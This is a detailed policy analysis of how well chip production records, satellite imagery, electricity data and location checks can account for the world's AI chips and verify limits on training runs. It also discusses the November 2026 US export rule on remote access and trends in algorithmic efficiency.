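Under the rule, a foundry's own certificate counts only if the foundry packages the chip outside China and Macau. CSIS's Lin and Harithas cite reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders destined for packaging plants in China, even those of approved firms. They advised Chinese designers to find approved packaging firms elsewhere that could certify their chips.

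### The revision of November 2026

The route that Lin and Harithas recommended became much narrower on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change concerns designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and its effect depends on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based. The same rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centers.

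According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, foundries had used certificates from approved packaging firms to fast-track orders from designers in other countries. The US government sharply restricted this practice to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad. A packaging firm can count a chip's transistors correctly without knowing who owns the company that ordered it.

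The new rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, but keeps the 2025 presumption, whose survival had been in doubt. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China and, because of the risk of diversion, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in the last five countries if the exporter reports the sales.

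Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The rule extends to 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old, and Morales writes that it threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Few of these chips would be useful for training a large AI model, but a foundry that can't tell harmless orders from dangerous ones has to stop both until it has better evidence.

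A presumption is useful mainly because it gives customers a reason to disclose information that a foundry could not previously obtain, such as who owns the designer and what the packaged chip will contain. Its drawback is that missing information now blocks the sale, even though the foundry knows no more than before. Even when every form is complete, the foundry does not know who will use the finished chip. It only has better grounds for believing that the first buyer is genuine and that the chip is what the buyer says it is.

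### Why one case does not give a rate of diversion

Any percentage calculated from the Sophgo case depends almost entirely on the denominator, which makes it hard to apply to the rest of the industry. If Huawei received nearly all the dies made to Sophgo's design, the rate for that design was close to 100%. The 58,000 wafers would be about 15% of the roughly 400,000 that the four big American designers used for AI chips in 2025, and less than 2% of that year's world supply of advanced wafers. The last two comparisons are only for scale, since TSMC made Sophgo's dies in earlier years and with an older process.

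None of these percentages is the chance that a new order is fraudulent. To estimate that, investigators would need to trace the chips from a random sample of orders. The Sophgo case, by contrast, became public because Huawei sold a well-known product and TechInsights, a laboratory that specializes in such products, opened it. If Huawei had put the dies into machines for a closed government data center, TechInsights would probably never have obtained one.

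The absence of a second public case of this size is also weak evidence, because it could mean that foundries and governments now stop such orders or that other buyers hide them better. Members of Congress have not settled the question either. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reporting that uncertainty over the foundry rule might be letting "an unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether it had found any diversion caused by foundries not following the rule.

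At least one buyer used another company's name to obtain 2 million or more AI dies from TSMC, the world's most advanced foundry, and TSMC's own count did not reveal this. An inspectorate that adjusted its estimate of China's chip stock for this case would have to add hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. That adjustment would be a minimum, because the inspectorate would have no basis for deciding how many more to add for undiscovered cases.

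## How much of the world's chip stock can be located

To find out how many AI chips could be sitting in undeclared places, an inspectorate can draw up a balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips retired − chips at known sites

Production data supply only the first term. The second has to come from owners, and the third from satellite images, building permits, company statements and visits. Any error in these terms carries over into the result, so if the production count is a million too high, the estimate of hidden chips will also be a million too high.

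### Filling in the balance

Koopmanschap and Barten fill in most of this balance with Epoch AI's estimates. They count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and placed 15% at identified sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

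These numbers are H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis from June 2026, gives the same 20.2 million in H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million also appears to be in H100-equivalents, because China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s alone. The units are easy to confuse because the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 was also about 20 million. The difference matters to an inspector who has to find the chips, because a million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells or more than 3 million of its older A100s.

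The 15% is also out of date. It goes back to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which placed about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites when the world total was roughly 15 million. By March 31, 2026, identified sites held 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26%. With the March figures, the balance looks like this:

| Part of the balance | Million H100-equivalents |
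|---|---|
| Sold | 20.2 |
| Retired | not subtracted |
| At identified sites | 5.2 |
| Named owner, site unknown | at least 10.5 |
| No named owner, site unknown | at most 4.5 |

The split between the last two rows is approximate because a few chips at identified sites have no named owner.

Epoch AI has since identified many more sites. The *Methodology* for its *AI data centers* database estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites.

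Even so, the number of chips without a known location has probably grown. In late November, according to Epoch AI, the five largest sites held about 4.9 million H100-equivalents and had 4.4 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The database then covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts. If all 99 held as much per gigawatt as the top five, they would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. At 46% coverage, the world total would be about 37 million, with 20 million at unknown sites, compared with 15 million in March. This estimate is rough, and the range around the 46% would allow anywhere from 5 million to 40 million at unknown sites.

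### Retired chips and chips in transit

Epoch AI's total is cumulative, so it includes chips that owners have since scrapped. There is little evidence on how many chips owners scrap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership estimates assumes that CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs in 2023 and none since. CoreWeave had about 500,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025. Leaving out retirements therefore causes only a small error while demand keeps old chips in use, but the error will grow once owners start replacing the millions of chips they bought in 2024 and 2025.

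Chips that have left the factory but are not running yet make a much larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, on trucks or in half-finished data centers. That is nearly as many as have no named owner. Epoch AI derived the 16 million figure by assuming that chips start working three months after their sale, and a longer delay would widen the gap.

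The delay varies even within one company. Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave took about three months to start using new chips in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the chips may still be two stops away from their data center. The total excludes Nvidia's unsold chips. Nvidia's inventory, including parts, was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

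A useful balance therefore needs another line for chips in transit and storage. Without it, inspectors would mistake millions of ordinary deliveries for hidden chips. The total on that line would also keep growing, because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Why an owner is not a location

Epoch AI estimates who bought 15.7 million H100-equivalents without tracking the chips from the factory. For Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, it starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half between them using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment and buildings. It estimates Microsoft's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue at 21% and Meta's at about 13%.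 Because large customers probably pay 5% to 10% less per chip, Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3% to 6%.

The result is an estimate for each of seven American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The estimates include no serial numbers and almost no addresses.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, a quarter of the world's total. But the Google sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026 add up to about 940,000 at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of Google's total. Google runs many data centers, and Epoch AI leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the gap is no reason to suspect Google of hiding chips.

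Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025 and had installed about half of them at one site in Abilene, Texas, by September. However, Epoch AI's June list puts Abilene at only 130,000 in late September and 250,000 in late December. Depending on which September figure is right, Epoch AI could locate either about half of Oracle's new chips or about a quarter.

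The owner's home country is not a reliable guide to a chip's location, since American companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore does not assign chips to countries. It also counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the customer that uses them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

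Sometimes the chips' location is known but their owner isn't. Epoch AI's June list includes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, but gives no owner or user for the chips.

### The largest cluster that could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten use the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner to put a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of these with more work, which would limit a hidden cluster to about that size.

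The step from 4.5 million to one million is a plausible judgment, not a calculation. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and they may own most of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI can't assign. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia also earned 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly projects in countries such as Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Most of these buyers are not secret, but nobody has added up their chips.

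A bigger weakness is that the bound counts every chip with a named owner as accounted for, even though more than 10 million H100-equivalents with named owners have no known site. Inspectors can reasonably ignore these chips if they are looking for a private group hiding from its own government, but not if the suspect is a government with authority over one of the owners.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of the total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April Epoch AI corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had made both that category and the world total too high by about a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the biggest hidden cluster that the balance is supposed to rule out.

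A million H100-equivalents at a single site would be hard to miss anyway. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, such a site would draw about a gigawatt, and in late November 2026 only two known sites, xAI's Colossus 2 and Abilene, had that much computing power. The bound is more useful for many smaller sites. The same million could be spread across 100 sites of 10,000 each, about the smallest size that satellites reliably reveal.

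The seven named owners could do the most to improve the balance. If they declared how many chips they keep at each site, and inspectors confirmed a sample, more than 10 million H100-equivalents would move to the row for known sites. This would not reduce the 4.5 million, but it would make the bound much more credible, because inspectors would no longer have to take the location of the other chips on trust.

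CoreWeave is publicly traded and has reported both its number of GPUs and its power capacity, so Epoch AI can estimate its working chips at 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of only 758,000 to 805,000. If the other neoclouds published the same figures, Epoch AI could attribute much of the 4.5 million in the "Other" category to specific companies.

After that, the production count would become the limiting factor. To rule out a gap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the combined error in all the terms would have to stay below 0.5% for a stock of 20.2 million, or below 0.3% for a stock of 37 million. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's total shipments was off by 2%, which is very good for an outsider but not nearly accurate enough for this purpose. Inspectors who count chips as they leave the test line might reach the necessary accuracy.

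### What satellite images reveal

Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers in satellite images mainly by the combination of cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

Epoch AI estimates a building's cooling capacity from details in the images, such as the number and size of the fans, and uses it to calculate the power available for computing. It expects 80% of these power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the images don't show which chips are inside, and the cooling units might look the same for different types. A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 68,000 H100s or about 48,000 Blackwell B200s, and the B200s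 would have the computing speed of roughly 120,000 H100s.

If Epoch AI does not know the type of chip at a site, it infers the type from its estimates of what the owner has bought. The figure for chips at known sites therefore depends partly on the same sales data it is subtracted from to get the balance. If Epoch AI overestimates how many Blackwells a company has bought, both figures will be too high, and the errors may partly cancel out unnoticed.

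Epoch AI warns that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power. Coverage is also better in the United States, because many local governments there publish building and air quality permits online. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites in the database were in China, and that this reflects what open sources can verify rather than where companies are building. The only Chinese site in Epoch AI's June list was one of Alibaba's, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of what Chinese customers had acquired through known channels.

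Smaller data centers are harder to find. Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every test site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis. Since the test included no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could be well below 10. The detection rate also does not measure how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake, which matters if inspectors have to visit every flagged building.

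There is a physical reason to expect a limit in this range, though. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual. Smaller sites use equipment that is common elsewhere:

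| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from above | Data centers of any kind with at least this much power, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for the building's size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits into a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

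All of this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research can.

### What electricity data add

Koopmanschap and Barten expect electricity records to have much the same limits as satellite images. A utility would notice a customer that constantly draws 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants do this too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which together could draw more than 10,000 megawatts. Power data therefore work best as a check on sites that look suspicious for another reason.

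*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study by Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute, is more optimistic about locating small sites. It considers a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. With servers and cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American households, so an ordinary home is an unlikely location. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 use more than 25 kilowatts on average.

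The cluster stands out because it runs day and night. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is a customer's average power use divided by its peak. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster in constant use comes close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to check about 7,000 buildings without a cluster, which is a manageable number. However, the 796 buildings were not a random sample, and a model of the whole American building stock suggests that such steady use is much rarer.

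Canada's experience suggests this kind of search can work. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility BC Hydro used about 9,000 devices to compare the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the 16-chip cluster.

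If the cluster's power use does not stand out from the rest of the customer's use, inspectors have to visit buildings. Parshall's estimates of up to tens of thousands of inspections a year apply to this case. The number depends on how many hidden sites there are. Inspectors would need about 28,000 visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 hidden sites among 943,000 buildings, and about 2,800 if there were 1,000 hidden sites.

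A successful search of this kind could reveal that a hidden network exists, and the first site might lead investigators to others, but it would not show how many chips were still missing. Parshall's figures cover only power from the public grid in the United States. To get similar data in another country, inspectors would need its government or utilities to cooperate.

### How fast a factory count goes out of date

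Chips can leave their recorded location soon after delivery. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the other 50,000 as chips that may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this in court.

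US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025 alone. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the case, those servers would contain about 16,000 GPUs, all of which would be listed in the wrong place in a registry based on original delivery addresses.

Publicly alleged cases of chip smuggling to China add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all such smuggling is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock. It combines two methods, one based on chips that went missing on their way to customers (530,000) and one based on the number and size of Chinese resellers (700,000). The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes publicly known, which Epoch AI can only narrow down to between 10% and 80%. The two methods give similar results, which is somewhat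 reassuring, although some of the same cases appear in both.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 of these H100-equivalents in 2025, or 40,000 a month, enough to fill four sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Smuggling changes the national totals in the balance but not the world total. Adding the full 660,000 to the 1.12 million that Chinese customers acquired through known channels gives about 1.8 million, so a treaty that set a limit for each country would start with a figure for China that was more than a third too low.

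### Checking a chip's location by signal

Regulators could keep location records more current by having the chips report in. In the method that most proposals favor, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal over the network, and the chip replies with a message that proves its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

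maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that replies to a landmark server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from it. The chip is usually much closer, since signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and network equipment adds delays. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a quick reply to a server there can rule out a distant country, as researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. GPS is less suitable, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and can be forged.

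IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It concludes that combining signals with physical inspections would be the best available method, ahead of video checks or having owners mail in chips. It also finds significant shortcomings that it argues have received too little attention. According to the report, the system would help export controls mainly by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive.

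CSET also recommends that a single body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, which would amount to much of a chip registry. IAPS expects the method to work better with a central registry, because a measured location is useful only if regulators can compare it with a declared one.

Among the remaining chips, the method would help most with those that have a named owner but no known site. It could confirm that they were in the right part of the world, but not that 10,000 of them were in one building, since an extra millisecond of delay corresponds to as much as 150 kilometers. A chip that does not reply may be broken, switched off or somewhere it should not be, so an inspector has to go and look. Like random checks, the method would miss any chip that was never on the list.

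## What a chip count says about training runs

If inspectors knew the location and owner of every AI chip, they could calculate the largest training run that each owner's chips could have carried out. They still could not tell whether the run took place. The calculation rests on one formula:

training FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches during the run, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

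An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the formula gives:

chips = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

That is about 0.14% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count of the world's stock. Other sizes and lengths of run, at the same utilization, need these numbers of H100s:

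| Size of run (FLOP) | 30 days | 100 days | One year | Share of world stock for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 2,900 | 790 | 0.014% |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 29,000 | 7,900 | 0.14% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 482,000 | 145,000 | 40,000 | 0.7% |
| 10^27 | 965,000 | 289,000 | 79,000 | 1.4% |

In 100 days, the whole stock could perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is enough for one training run 140 times the size of Grok 4's, if anyone could connect all the chips, or for 700 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 7,000 runs of 10^25. The same stock is also consistent with no training at all, since every chip could be used to answer users' questions.

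A chip count is strong evidence about training runs only when the owner has few chips. Someone with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector who trusts the count and is enforcing a limit of that size can safely ignore that owner. We can learn very little from the count about large owners. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 150,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, but even the lowest would allow five runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the choice of estimate hardly affects whether China could carry out such a run.

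### The terms that a chip plant does not know

A chip plant's records can supply two of the four terms in the formula, the number of chips and their rated speed. Utilization depends on the developer's software and the network between the chips. At 30% utilization, the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 39,000 H100s, and at 50% it needs 23,000.

A chip's rated speed is higher for shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same run might need only 14,500 chips if the developer can train with 8 bits. A treaty that sets a limit in FLOP therefore has to state how it counts operations on numbers of different lengths.

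Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can rarely check their estimates of it. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

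backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that according to Anthropic the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, revised one of them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, the work of about 50,000 H100s. The new guess is about 25,000 H100s. By the formula, 25,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits Anthropic's statement.

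To reach that result, Nesov changed the numerical precision, utilization, model size and amount of training text. An exact count of Anthropic's chips would not have provided any of these.

### Training and serving users on the same hardware

A company can move chips between training and serving users without buying or selling any. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down this way. In its hypothetical example, a company that is racing ahead spends 66% of its computing power on making models more capable. After the company agrees to slow down, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. If the company has a million H100-equivalents, 460,000 of them move to other uses, but the chip count stays the same.

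Even the reduced share would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about seven runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days. An inspector would also need to know how much of that share went into one run and how much into experiments.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. The model spends much of this stage producing answers, which takes the same chip operations as answering a user. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for a model and 70% of that goes into producing such answers. Under a treaty that counted only the operations that adjust the model's parameters, the total would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model might be permitted. Dean and Larsen list these practice answers under internal inference, but count inference that helps to train a more capable model as capabilities work. They also have a separate category for customer conversations that the company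 later uses to train its next model.

As a remedy, Dean and Larsen propose that the company log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, the user and, depending on the kind of job, the model or the code and data. The company would publish a summary, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because it would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think the error could be kept to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, it equals 60,000 chips in the example, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With an error of that size, an auditor could tell whether a company had broadly shifted its effort but could not rule out a particular run.

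Anthropic has begun to publish such information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check the snapshot.

### Why chip output cannot date a run

By Epoch AI's estimates, a chip starts work about seven months after the foundry makes its die. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post. A run that used January's dies from start to finish would therefore end around November at the earliest.

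This delay makes production data useful as a warning. If a country's plants double their output of AI chips in January, a treaty body has about half a year before the extra chips can be used, and longer before they can produce a large model. But the data only give the earliest possible date for a training run, because chips keep working for years. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could complete 18 runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another, in five years. The delivery records would be the same whether it did all 18 or its owner used it to serve customers for four years and then trained one model in the fifth.

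Owners also put off runs they have the chips for. Nesov refers to a large training run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 as part of its voluntary steps to slow down. Production data would not reveal this decision, or a later decision to start early.

Outsiders may not learn of a run even after it has ended. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the data Kaplan published include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The first had existed for more than three months before Anthropic disclosed it.

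### Rented chips and the remote-access rule

Companies that train large models, including OpenAI, often rent the chips. Export controls that track chips to their buyers don't cover the companies that rent them, and until November 2026 a Chinese company could use chips in a foreign data center even if it could not have imported them.

The US rule of November 19, 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With the rounded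 speed used above, an H100 has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

This limit on speed also restricts the size of a training run. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. A Chinese customer could try to rent just under the limit at 39 separate data centers and combine them to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The rule addresses this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unit. It is still unsettled how the computing power will be added up in practice, and Morrison Foerster names this as a key issue for companies to raise in the public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

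The rule still applies after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia serves local customers for a year and then rents its chips to a Chinese developer, the change of use can itself require a license. Data centers that already served such developers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

Applying the rule requires knowing who the tenant is, who owns it, and how much computing power it uses. The cloud company has this information in its contracts and bills, while the chip plant has at most the cloud company's name. But a tenant can be a front for someone else, which is the problem TSMC had with Sophgo. Dean and Larsen list outside computing among the tricks that worry them most, because a company could report honestly on its own chips and do the forbidden work on rented ones.

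The rule also covers only computing for companies from certain countries. It applies whatever they compute, so a Chinese firm that rents 1,000 H100s can trigger the license requirement whether it uses them to train a model or run a chatbot. Enforcing a treaty that limited training everywhere would require knowing who was renting the chips and what they were running on them.

### Runs spread over several sites

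The tenant, or an owner with several buildings, can also split a run across sites. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange their changes to the model and combine them so that the copies match again.

A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why the links between the sites matter. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of 100 billion bits per second takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange everything after every step, the chips compute for 20 seconds and then sit idle for 160. Utilization would fall from 40% to about 4%, and the run would need nine times as many chips. If the sites exchange only after every 500 steps, the chips compute for almost three hours between exchanges and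 lose less than 2% of their time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

Google and OpenAI have both trained models across several clusters, so splitting a run works at large scale, at least with the connections such companies can afford. Scher and Thiergart's example assumed that splitting a run might raise its cost by 30%. If the 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needed 30% more chips, it would use about 38,000 H100s. A developer could divide them among four buildings, each just below the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites can reliably detect a data center.

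The factory's delivery records might show that four buildings each received 9,400 chips, but the records would look the same whether the four worked together on one model or served four unrelated sets of customers. Data traffic between the buildings would be a better clue, though there is less of it to observe when the sites exchange updates less often.

### Less computation for the same model

A FLOP threshold makes sense only if a model's abilities depend closely on the computation used to train it, and that link has weakened. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models. Several of the 2026 Claude models below that figure had advanced the state of the art. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI law SB 53, and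 since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

With the lower threshold, inspectors would have to look for 2,900 H100s over 100 days instead of 29,000, and that threshold would not stay adequate for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, twice the rate in the 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. For a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how many H100s would be enough to train an equally capable one in 100 days.

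| Years from now | H100s, if efficiency triples each year | H100s, if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells is about as fast as 180 H100s. If the sixfold rate held for three years, one rack would be enough, and no production count could be accurate enough to rule out a missing rack.

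The last rows are probably too pessimistic, however, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a change to a model's design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. An efficiency gain measured on the largest runs may therefore be smaller for someone training on a hundred chips.

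Experiments on small models support the same conclusion. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. (This Patel is not the one behind the Huawei estimates.) At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. That is far below sixfold a year, though the tests used fairly easy questions and left out whatever the leading companies keep secret. The large contribution from data is still bad news for inspectors, because anyone can download a public dataset.

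### A sudden change that chip output did not predict

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

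Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. The world's stock of AI chips grew about tenfold over roughly the same period. An inspector who inferred OpenAI's pretraining progress from chip output would have expected it to be steady and rapid, and then been surprised by how quickly it changed in 2026.

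The cause of the change is less clear. gw proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that was already available. gw does not insist that this is true, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If so, chips did matter, but their effect was delayed. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small.

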